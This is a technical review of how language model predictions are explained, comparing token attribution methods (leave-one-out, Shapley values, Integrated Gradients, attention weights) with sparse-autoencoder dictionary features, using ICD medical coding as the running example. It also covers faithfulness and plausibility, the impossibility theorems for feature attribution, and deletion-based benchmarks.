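# Token attribution and dictionary features as explanations of language model predictions

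## Tokens and features as units of explanation

A language model that classifies text gives each document one or more labels, such as a topic, a sentiment or a diagnosis. An explanation of such a prediction describes what led the model to it. The most common kind is token attribution, which scores each token for its contribution to the label. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that the model processes, and software usually displays their scores as highlighting. A newer kind uses dictionary features, which are recurring patterns in the model's internal numbers. Each feature has a short description of what it responds to, such as "failure of wound healing".

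Medical coding gives a practical reason to want the newer kind. Hospitals translate patients' records into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny et al., 2025) notes that a patient's codes and main diagnosis determine how much the hospital gets paid. A coder may have to read thousands of words to choose among more than 140,000 codes (Edin, Borgholt et al., 2024, *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*). Models can suggest codes, but without good highlighting the coder still has to search for the passage that justifies each suggestion.

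Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*, describe a case where it does not. For code 998.59, postoperative wound infection, the highlighting fell on the word "and". The next words in their example fragment, "wound breakdown dehiscence", are better evidence (dehiscence is the reopening of a surgical wound). In a similar case from another model, listed in *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023), human coders justified a code for aortic valve disorders with "aortic stenosis", but the model highlighted "Sj". Edin and colleagues found that this type of highlighting often falls on tokens with no letters or digits, such as punctuation. Those made up 32.2% of the tokens in their test documents but only 5.8% of the tokens that coders had marked as evidence.

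### From words to label probabilities

A text classifier first cuts the text into tokens and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. At this stage, "and" has the same embedding in every document. The embeddings then pass through a series of layers (twelve in the standard version of BERT, a much-studied language model from 2018). Each layer recomputes the embedding at every position by mixing in information from the other positions, with weights that depend on the text. After the last layer, a final component turns the embeddings into one probability per label.

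In medical coding that component is often label attention. For each code it computes a weight aᵢ for every position i and forms the sum

a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ,

where hᵢ is the last-layer embedding at position i. The code's probability depends on this sum, and the highlighting displays the weights. So a large weight on "and" means that the embedding at that position counted for a lot. Whether the word "and" counted for a lot is another matter, because by the last layer the embedding there contains much more than the word.

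*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured how much each input token influences each embedding in BERT, based on how sensitive the embedding is to small changes in that token. The token at the embedding's own position had a median share of 30.6% of the total influence after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. That is still well above an even split, which would be under 2% because the sentences averaged 58 tokens, but in the last two layers about 30% of embeddings were influenced more by some other token than by their own. Even so, a simple learned transformation could match 93% of last-layer embeddings to the right token in the sentence. An embedding at the position of "and" therefore keeps a clear trace of "and", although most of its content comes from other tokens.

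The embeddings of common function words seem to depend especially strongly on the surrounding text. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared the embeddings of the same word across many sentences and found that words like "the" and "of" vary more than almost any others. In ELMo, one of the three models in the study, "and" was among the five most variable words. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2025) tested this more directly in newer models by training a network to reconstruct the preceding text from the embeddings of a single token. Determiners, prepositions and punctuation gave the best reconstructions, while nouns were among the worst.

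Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted such words from exam questions. Without stop words (very common words such as "the" and "and"), the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU fell from 43.0% to 36.5%. It fell to 40.3% when GPT-4o deleted only the stop words and punctuation it classified as safe to remove. This is weaker evidence than the reconstructions, because text with missing words is unlike the model's training text, and that alone could lower accuracy.

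Edin and colleagues suggest that a medical coding model may store information about the context at uninformative positions, where the final attention layer picks it up. Training does not penalize any of these positions more than the others, so the ones used could change between training runs. That would fit their finding that attention-based explanations varied about three times as much between runs as gradient-based ones, but they did not test this hypothesis directly.

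### Where the evidence was, and what the model represented

A token score shows where in the input a prediction was influenced. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) represents the whole explanation as a list (a₁, …, aₙ), with one number per input token. The list doesn't describe how the model interpreted any of the tokens.

A dictionary feature addresses this second question. It consists of a direction in embedding space and an activation, a number that measures how strongly that direction is present at a given position. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a few entries of a large dictionary. When Wu and colleagues applied one to the embedding of "and", they got three features, which they describe as prepositions and conjunctions, removal of damaged tissue, and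 failure of wound healing. On this reading, highlighting "and" was reasonable because its position held information about a wound.

Wu and colleagues attribute the puzzling highlight to superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Superposition could explain why nobody can read the wound information directly from the raw numbers, but it does not explain how that information got to "and". The mixing between positions seems a better explanation for that.

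The difference between "where" and "what" is easiest to see in images. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows three portraits that a network sorted into three age groups. The heatmaps highlight the eye region in all three. The researchers found what distinguished the predictions only when they looked at which internal units mattered and at example images for those units: large irises for the child, more visible eyebrows and white of the eye for the young adult, and heavy wrinkles for the person over 60.

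The feature's activation at "and" does not show which input words the wound information came from, or whether the model uses that information in its prediction. Achtibat and colleagues found that the inputs that activate a unit most strongly are not always those where the unit matters for the prediction.

The two units also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, for example "in this patient's note, the word 'dehiscence' raised the probability of the wound code". A global explanation covers the model's behavior across inputs, for example "this feature responds to failed wound healing in any note". The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes heatmaps as inherently local and mappings from concepts to internal features as inherently global. Explaining a single prediction through dictionary features combines the two, since the activation comes from the document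 being explained and the feature's description comes from many others. A description that fits most of a feature's occurrences can therefore be wrong for its occurrence in that document.

### Two ways to fail

A highlight that looks wrong may give a high score to a word that had little effect on the output. It may also be accurate and still explain next to nothing, because a word with a number attached is too poor a unit of explanation. People often confuse these two faults, but Bastings and Filippova (2020) treat them separately in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. They object that attention weights apply at one point in the computation, to embeddings that may already contain information from other inputs, and they prefer methods that trace the whole path from the input words to the output. They add that even a good set of per-token scores is an explanation "only in a very narrow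 sense".

Sun illustrates the second fault with an example from fact-checking, in which a model compares a claim about someone called Rodney with evidence that also mentions Rodney. Separate scores for the two mentions may both be correct and still not show that the match between them supported the verdict. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives a starker example, in which a viewer cannot tell from heatmaps alone why a network labeled one picture as a dog or as a musical instrument.

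The highlight on "and" can be read as a claim about the input word or about the last-layer embedding at that position. If deleting "and" from the note barely changes the probability of the wound code, the first claim is false, but the second can still be true. Wu and colleagues take the second reading and conclude that the explanation needs a richer unit. Bastings and Filippova's argument suggests a different remedy: a method that traces the computation back to the input might credit "wound" and "dehiscence" instead, which would resolve the puzzle without a dictionary. The example alone doesn't show whether the fault lies in the unit or the attribution method.

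Dictionary features can fail in the same two ways. A feature's description can be wrong, in which case the explanation is wrong about the model, or it can be right but too broad to explain much. The two features found at "and" concern damaged tissue and poor healing, and neither description mentions infection, the subject of code 998.59. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and think their features probably represent broader concepts than the individual codes.

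### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. A highlight on "dehiscence" is faithful if that word raised the probability of the code. It is plausible if a coder finds the word a good reason for the code, even if the model did not use it.

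Simulatability is how well someone with the explanation can predict the model's outputs. For example, a coder who has studied the explanations for fifty notes might try to predict which codes the model will assign to the next one. In Jacovi and Goldberg's version, a person sees an input with its explanation and guesses the model's decision. Other researchers ask for predictions on inputs without explanations, which is harder. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that participants learned something from heatmaps about which image features a network was sensitive to, but that the heatmaps gave them very limited help in predicting its output on new images.

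An explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

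People also cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, since they would not need one if they already understood the model. This affects much of the evidence from medical coding. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) had a physician assess the text highlighted by an early coding model, and the physician found the highlighting meaningful. Beckh and colleagues found that the best of their models highlighted at least one token of the coders' own evidence in roughly 80% of cases. Both results concern plausibility, which matters to a coder who wants to find the right passage quickly. But a model can reach the right code for a bad reason, and a faithful explanation should then look bad. Edin and colleagues likewise argue that when a model misclassifies, its explanation can look plausible only if it does not reflect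 what the model did.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so someone can always find an input where it departs from the model. They propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. This seems right, and it makes comparisons important, since a degree of faithfulness means little on its own.

### Which evidence answers which question

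One property can hold without the others, so a good result on one question can leave the others unanswered. The table lists each question with the relevant evidence and a result that people might mistake for an answer.

| Question | Evidence that bears on it | Not enough by itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What can token scores express at all? | Mathematical results about the scoring methods | A few convincing examples |
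| Did the highlighted tokens drive the prediction? | Removing them and measuring the change in output | Overlap with experts' highlighting |
| Do features explain what highlighting leaves open? | Both kinds of explanation on the same predictions | A sensible-sounding feature description |
| Did the model use a feature? | Suppressing or strengthening the feature | The feature's presence in an embedding |
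| Does the learned dictionary deserve the credit? | The same tests on random directions, single neurons and supervised methods | A high score with no comparison |
| Can people predict what the model will do? | Their predictions on new inputs | Their ratings of how clear the explanation is |
| Can people find errors and unwanted cues? | The errors and cues they actually find | Success at predicting ordinary outputs |

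## How token scores are computed and what they leave out

Token attribution methods all give each token a score, but they measure different things. Some delete tokens and run the model again. Others use gradients, which estimate the effect of small changes to the embeddings. Attention-based highlighting displays weights that the model already computes.

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a sentiment model returns a single number, positive for praise and negative for criticism:

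| Text | Output |
| --- | --- |
| (empty) | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "bad" | −2 |
| "not bad" | +1 |

How much did each word contribute to the +1?

### Deleting words

Leave-one-out deletes one token at a time and records how far the output falls:

score of token i = f(text) − f(text without token i)

Deleting "not" leaves "bad", so "not" scores 1 − (−2) = 3. Deleting "bad" leaves "not", so "bad" scores 1 − (−1) = 2. The scores sum to 5, although the output for "not bad" is only 1 higher than for the empty text.

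Shapley values, which come from game theory, always sum to the right total. The calculation starts from the empty text, adds the words one at a time, and records how much the output changes as each word arrives. It then averages over all possible orders. Two words have two orders:

| Order | Change from adding "not" | Change from adding "bad" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "not" first | −1 − 0 = −1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
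| "bad" first | 1 − (−2) = 3 | −2 − 0 = −2 |
| Average | 1 | 0 |

For a text of n tokens, the Shapley value of token i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other tokens and v(S) is the output when only the tokens in S are present. The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before i.

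Both scores are correct, because they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures how the output would change if the word were deleted from the finished text. Deleting "bad" would turn mild praise into mild criticism, a drop of 2. A Shapley value measures the word's share of the change from the empty text to the full one. Adding "bad" lowers the output by 2 in one order and raises it by 2 in the other, so its share averages to 0 even though the model did not ignore the word.

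The two sets of scores treat the interaction between the words differently. On their own, the words contribute −1 and −2, which sum to −3, but the actual output is +1, so the combination adds 4. Leave-one-out adds the whole 4 to each word's score (−1 + 4 = 3 and −2 + 4 = 2) and therefore counts the interaction twice, while Shapley values add half of it to each.

Leave-one-out can also miss evidence completely. If a note mentions an infection twice and either mention is enough for the model to predict the code, deleting only one doesn't change the prediction, so both score 0. Shapley values would give each mention half the credit.

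*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method that applies Shapley values to model predictions. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions: the scores account for the whole output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context.

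Exact Shapley values require the model's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of the tokens. Wu and colleagues consider SHAP impractical for clinical notes with thousands of tokens. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper also introduces an approximation, Kernel SHAP, which runs the model on a sample of subsets and estimates the scores by weighted regression. LIME, an older, related method, also fits a linear model to the outputs for altered texts, but its users choose how much weight to give texts that are far from the original. In the "not bad" example, a linear regression with equal weight on all four texts gives the Shapley values, 1 and 0, while one with no weight on the empty text gives the leave-one-out scores, 3 and 2.

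### Following the gradient

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one number in the input changes slightly. Words cannot change slightly, but their embeddings can. Gradient times input multiplies each number in a token's embedding by its gradient and adds up the results:

score of token i = Σₖ xᵢₖ × ∂f/∂xᵢₖ,

where xᵢₖ is the k-th number in the embedding of token i. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all tokens at once.

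Scores computed from the gradient at the input fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x scores 0 even though it accounts for the entire output.

Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

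score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0 in the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough. For text, a token's score is the sum of the scores for all the numbers in its embedding, as in the formula in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022).

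The "not bad" example shows how these methods relate to deletion. If x and y represent "not" and "bad" on a scale from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), the function −x − 2y + 4xy matches all four outputs. When x and y are both 1, gradient times input gives "not" a score of 3 and "bad" a score of 2, the same as leave-one-out. Integrated Gradients gives them 1 and 0, the same as Shapley values.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can give different scores for the same input. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

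How much attribution methods disagree depends on how far the model is from linear. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) studies methods that are complete, give zero to inputs the model never uses, and respect sums of models. It shows that, for smooth models, all such methods equal a version of gradient times input plus a remainder, which is bounded by the model's curvature under one further condition. The choice among these methods therefore hardly matters for a nearly linear model. It can matter a great deal for language models, which process many combinations like "not bad", where one word changes the effect of another.

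### Attention weights

An attention layer computes a number eᵢ for each position and converts these numbers into positive weights that sum to 1:

aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

This conversion is called softmax. Label attention produces a separate set of weights for each medical code c:

Z = tanh(XW), A = softmax(ZW_c)

Each row of X is the last-layer embedding of one token. W is a learned matrix that all codes share, W_c is a learned vector for code c, and the softmax runs over the positions in the note.

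The model uses these weights to add up the embeddings, so they are part of the computation rather than an estimate. But each position contributes its weight times its embedding, and the highlighting shows only the weight. The weight is never negative, so readers cannot tell from it whether the position counted for or against the code. Different weights can also produce the same output, because moving all the weight from one position to another with an identical embedding changes nothing.

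For the same reason, nobody can work out the attention weights for "not bad" from the four outputs. Two models could give the same output for every possible text and still have different attention weights. Leave-one-out and Shapley values, when computed by deleting words, depend only on the outputs for texts, so they would be the same for both models. Integrated Gradients would be sure to give both models the same scores only if their outputs also matched for embeddings that correspond to no text.

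### What one number per token cannot express

A second sentiment model might return 0 for the empty text, 1 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 1 for "not bad". It scores "not" as positive and gives "bad" no weight. Its Shapley values are 1 and 0, the same as the first model's, so the highlighting would be identical even though the two models process the phrase very differently. A text of n tokens has 2ⁿ subsets, each with its own output, and n scores can reproduce all of those outputs only if the tokens don't interact.

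One remedy is to score groups of tokens as well. In the example, the three numbers −1, −2 and +4 (for "not", "bad" and their combination) describe the first model completely. More generally, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups can avoid this. But the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the length of the text.

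A score also doesn't show which meaning of a word the model used. In a clinical note, "discharge" can mean fluid from a wound or a patient's departure from the hospital. If the word raises the probability of a wound code by 0.2, its leave-one-out score is 0.2 whichever meaning the model used. A reader will usually pick the right meaning from the context and may assume that the model did too.

Token scores also omit the route that information took through the model. If deleting "dehiscence" lowers the probability of the wound code, the score combines the effects of every path from that word to the output. It does not show how much of the effect passed through the embedding at "and".

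Finally, missing words can be evidence. A model might assign a code for diabetes without complications because the note mentions none, which leaves no token to highlight. Lundberg and Lee's second condition gives absent features a score of zero. Using the empty text as the baseline does not help, because it mentions no complications either. Any effect of their absence is already included in the model's output for the empty text, which the scores do not divide among the tokens.

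### The choice of baseline

Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of assumptions. For Shapley values, they think the most consequential choice is often how to define an absent feature. To remove "bad" from "not bad", a program could replace it with a fixed placeholder, average the model's output over words drawn at random, or average it over words that plausibly follow "not". The last two give different results because the words in a text depend on each other.

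The baseline can change a token's score even when the model's outputs for all non-empty texts stay the same. Suppose the sentiment model returned +1 for the empty text instead of 0, perhaps because most of its training reviews were favorable. If its outputs for "not", "bad" and "not bad" stayed the same, so would the leave-one-out scores. But the Shapley value of "not" would fall from 1 to 0.5, and that of "bad" from 0 to −0.5.

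For Integrated Gradients on text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. They acknowledge that this is not a valid input, unlike the black image they use for vision models. They justify this choice by saying that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero.

Another problem is that most of the score comes from gradients at points between the baseline and the text, where the inputs don't correspond to words. Halfway along the line, for example, the model receives half of the embedding for "bad". Training did not determine how the model should respond to such inputs.

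*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaces the straight line with a path that stays closer to real words. At each step, the algorithm chooses a nearby word from the vocabulary and adjusts that word's embedding just enough that every coordinate keeps moving in one direction between the input and the baseline. On one sentiment dataset, the better of two versions reduced the average distance to the nearest real word by 34% to 43%, depending on the model. The method also did better than Integrated Gradients in most of the paper's tests of the resulting scores. This only partly solves the problem, because the adjusted points are still not words, and even a path through real words could produce sentences that nobody would write.

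### The impossibility theorems

Scores that add up to the model's output can be worthless for a common purpose, although they look more trustworthy than scores that don't. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for a user who sees only the scores and wants to know whether the output would rise, fall or stay the same if one input moved away from its current value.

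The main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- The input varies continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
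- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior within that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

The result holds for a single input because completeness fixes the score at f(x) − f(x′), and a curve can pass through both of those values whether it is rising, flat or falling at x. The score therefore carries no information about the curve's direction at x. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, because a model can be a sum of such curves.

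Formally, take any rule that uses the scores to decide between two possible behaviors. Call its worst-case rates of correct decisions for the two behaviors its sensitivity and specificity. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

and flipping a coin does equally well. A positive score therefore does not imply that increasing the input would increase the output, and a zero score does not imply that the model is insensitive to it.

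These are worst-case results, and attribution methods might do better on real models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all their experiments, which covered five tabular and three image datasets but no text.

The theorems leave several options open. For linear models, complete and linear scores give the right answer. Plain gradients detect whether a model is sensitive to sufficiently small changes. A user can also run the model on many altered inputs. In one of the paper's examples, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect whether a model depended on any of ten pixels, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms.

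The theorem concerns what a user can infer from the scores of methods that have both completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Other papers sometimes misstate it. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, incorrectly write that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

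Caraker and colleagues give a computer-checked proof of a different impossibility result. When two features carry nearly the same information, different training runs can produce equally good models that rely on different ones. No single ranking of all the features can then match all of these models and stay the same after retraining. The theorem is about a feature's overall importance to a model, not its score in one prediction. Clinical notes often state the same fact several times, so a similar problem seems likely there.

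The proof of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorems uses curves that have no counterpart for tokens, because a word is either present or absent. A coder mostly wants to know what would happen without a word. If a model adds up the effects of words, and the baseline is the text with the words deleted, complete and linear scores give the exact effect of deleting each word. Scores can still mislead about deletion, but only when words interact. For example, "bad" scored 0 even though deleting it changed the output by 2.

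The score for "bad" compares it with a blank, so it gives no information about how the prediction would change if "bad" were replaced with "poor" or "awful". Bilodeau and colleagues expect their proof to extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, which would include words drawn from a vocabulary of thousands.

### Would dictionary features escape the theorems?

SHAP and Integrated Gradients can score any numerical quantity inside a model, including the activations of dictionary features. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), for example, extends Integrated Gradients to internal neurons. The theorems still apply when the scored units have meaningful descriptions. If anything, activations fit the continuity assumption better than tokens do, since activations can take any value within a range.

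Whether the richness assumption holds depends on how much of the model comes after the dictionary. If the dictionary is in a middle layer, many layers follow, and the theorems probably apply. In that case, a positive score for "failure of wound healing" would not guarantee that strengthening the feature raises the probability of a wound code. Wu and colleagues apply their dictionary to the last layer, where only label attention and a final component remain. If the attention weights were constant, this part of the model would be close to linear, and complete and linear scores would be nearly exact. But the weights change with the activations, so it is unclear whether the theorems apply.

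Wu and colleagues avoid the issue by using leave-one-out on features. They replace a token's embedding x with

x − sᵢdᵢ,

where sᵢ is the feature's activation and dᵢ its direction, and measure how much each code's probability changes. These scores need not sum to anything, so the theorems do not cover them. They do have the usual weakness of leave-one-out: if two features both represent the infection and either is enough for the code, each can score zero.

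Complete scores would have another problem because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the dictionary does not rebuild embeddings perfectly. The features' scores would add up to the output for the rebuilt embedding, not the original one. Accounting for the difference would require a score for the reconstruction error, which has no description.

Most features are inactive at most positions, so using zero as the baseline for a single feature is less artificial than feeding the model half a word. But setting every feature to zero at once, as a complete method would, produces an embedding that probably matches no real text.

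### The case for token scores

Token scores are easy to obtain. The model already computes attention weights when it makes a prediction, gradient times input takes one backward pass, and Integrated Gradients usually takes a few hundred backward passes at most. Leave-one-out runs the model once per token, which is slow for a long note, but it works on any model that accepts text, even if its internals are inaccessible. A dictionary has to be trained first, separately for each model. Wu and colleagues trained theirs on 38,427 clinical notes.

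Token scores also point to text that a reader can check. A coder who sees "dehiscence" highlighted can read the sentence and decide whether it justifies the code. This works even if the score reveals little about the model, because the evidence is in the patient's record. A description such as "failure of wound healing" gives the coder no passage to read, so it is harder to check against the note. A leave-one-out score is also easy to test by deleting the word and running the model again.

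Token scores are best suited to decisions that depend on a few specific words. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. For spoken commands, removing whole words gave fairly consistent scores across retrained models. No attribution method was reliable for speaker identification, where the evidence is spread over the whole recording. Many medical codes resemble the commands, since a phrase like "aortic stenosis" can justify a code by itself.

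## Tests of whether highlighted tokens drove the prediction

If a highlighted word drove a prediction, deleting it should change the model's output, and the word alone should produce nearly the same output as the full text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these two expectations into scores that are now standard. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. For a text x, a set of highlighted words r, and the probability f of the label that the model predicted,

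comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose a model gives a wound code a probability of 0.90 for some note:

| Highlighted word | Probability without the word | Probability from the word alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "dehiscence" | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
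| "and" | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.85 |

The test needs both scores because comprehensiveness, like leave-one-out, can miss evidence that appears more than once in a note. The sufficiency score would still be low, since one mention is enough to predict the code.

Attribution methods rank all tokens instead of choosing a few, so DeYoung and colleagues deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and averaged the results. This gave the following comprehensiveness scores on the five datasets where they used BERT:

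| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movie reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI (inference between sentences) | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

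Attention had lower comprehensiveness than gradients and LIME on all seven datasets, and on the fact-checking data it barely beat a random order. Yet on five of the seven it agreed better than LIME with the evidence people had marked, so a method can be more plausible than another despite being less faithful. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that the evidence people mark does not necessarily score well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency either.

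### Comparing scores between models

These scores can rank methods on one model, but they are a poor way to compare models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show why with two models that simply add up the contributions of four inputs. One model adds 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The other adds 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. In both cases the correct explanation is obvious, and deleting the inputs in order of importance lowers the output as follows:

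- 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 for the model that spreads its weight, an average of 0.75
- 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 for the model that concentrates it, an average of 0.90

Both explanations are perfect. One gets a better score only because its model relies on fewer inputs.

The effect is large in real models. On one dataset, the highest score that any ordering of the words could reach averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 could be nearly perfect for the first model and quite poor for the second. *Normalized AOPC* rescales each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text. Finding these limits exactly requires trying every order of deletion, which is practical only for very short texts, so the paper uses a search procedure to approximate them for longer ones. Rescaling changed which models looked most faithful. The paper also lists eleven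 studies from leading machine learning venues that compared unscaled scores between models.

### Texts the model never saw

The main objection to deletion tests is that a review with a tenth of its words missing is unlike anything in the training data. The model's prediction may change because the text is strange rather than because the missing words mattered.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that this can badly distort the scores. They trained a BERT model to recognize whether a text was complete, contained only the highlighted words, or had those words removed. Their system returned the original model's output for complete texts and whatever probability gave the best score for the other two kinds. Predictions and highlights for ordinary texts stayed the same, but on movie reviews the comprehensiveness of attention rose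 from 0.18 to 0.89. Random highlighting reached 0.65 with this manipulation, while LIME, the best-scoring method without it, reached 0.38.

Published scores still have some value, because developers don't build ordinary models to do well on deletion tests. But comprehensiveness depends on how a model responds to texts with tokens removed, and training on complete texts does little to determine that response.

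Researchers have proposed three main repairs:

- Delete the highest-scoring words from the training and test texts, train a new model, and see how far its accuracy falls. This procedure is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain".
- Add randomly masked copies of the training texts from the start, so that the model is used to missing words.
- Replace each word with words that a masked language model, such as BERT, considers likely in that position.

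Hsia and colleagues object that retraining produces a different model from the one being explained. Retraining can also hide a correct explanation. If notes usually mention an infection twice and one mention is removed, the new model can learn to use the other. Training on masked texts avoids the mismatch between models if the developer uses the resulting model. It is therefore the better fix for a new system, but it doesn't help with an existing one.

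Replacing words with likely alternatives sounds the most natural, but it has a flaw that Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) describe in *Double Trouble*. They studied a method called input marginalization, which compares the output for the original text with an average over likely replacements. Leaving aside a conversion to log-odds, the score of a word is

f(x) − Σ p(w) f(x with w in its place),

where p(w) is the probability that BERT gives to the word w in that position. The original word is usually among the candidates. In the phrase "a good stepping stone", BERT gave "stepping" a probability of 0.98. The average then consists almost entirely of the original output, and the score can be only about 2% of the difference that another word would make. The word scores near zero however much the classifier depends on it. When Pham and colleagues randomized weights in the classifier, three times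 over, the scores of such words stayed near zero.

They also found that deletion tests favor methods that alter the text the same way the test does. On movie-review sentences, leave-one-out came first and input marginalization last when the test deleted words, but input marginalization came first when the test replaced words using BERT. LIME also computes its scores by removing words, which is a reason to discount part of its lead in the ERASER results.

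Under ROAR, input marginalization was no better than leave-one-out. Deleting the 10% of words that each method ranked highest lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 76.2% for input marginalization and to 74.6% for leave-one-out (lower is better). Realistic replacement did, however, help LIME, which removes about half of the words at a time and so produces much stranger texts than leave-one-out does. LIME's ROAR results improved consistently, but its agreement with human annotations did not.

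### The dispute over attention

The best-known debate about faithfulness concerns attention weights. It began in 2019 and at first dealt mainly with LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores, and found that they often agreed poorly. They could also often find very different attention weights that left a prediction almost unchanged. If two incompatible highlights fit the same prediction, it is hard to call either one the reason for it. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith set attention weights to zero one at a time and counted how many they had to remove before the predicted label changed. They often had to remove more weights when they started with the largest than when they followed an order based on gradients.

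In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each prediction while leaving the rest of the model alone, although a model learns its attention weights together with the rest of its parameters. They instead trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention weights. They then gave the original and alternative weights to a much simpler network that processes each word separately. The original weights helped this network more, so they carried information about which words were useful. On some datasets, equal weights for all words worked about as well as learned ones, so those datasets cannot settle whether attention explains predictions.

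These findings are compatible because attention weights can carry information about useful words and still rank them badly. The ERASER results support the critics about the ranking, which is what a person looking at highlighting relies on. In medical coding, however, Edin and colleagues judged attention more faithful overall than the gradient methods they tried, although its sufficiency was poor.

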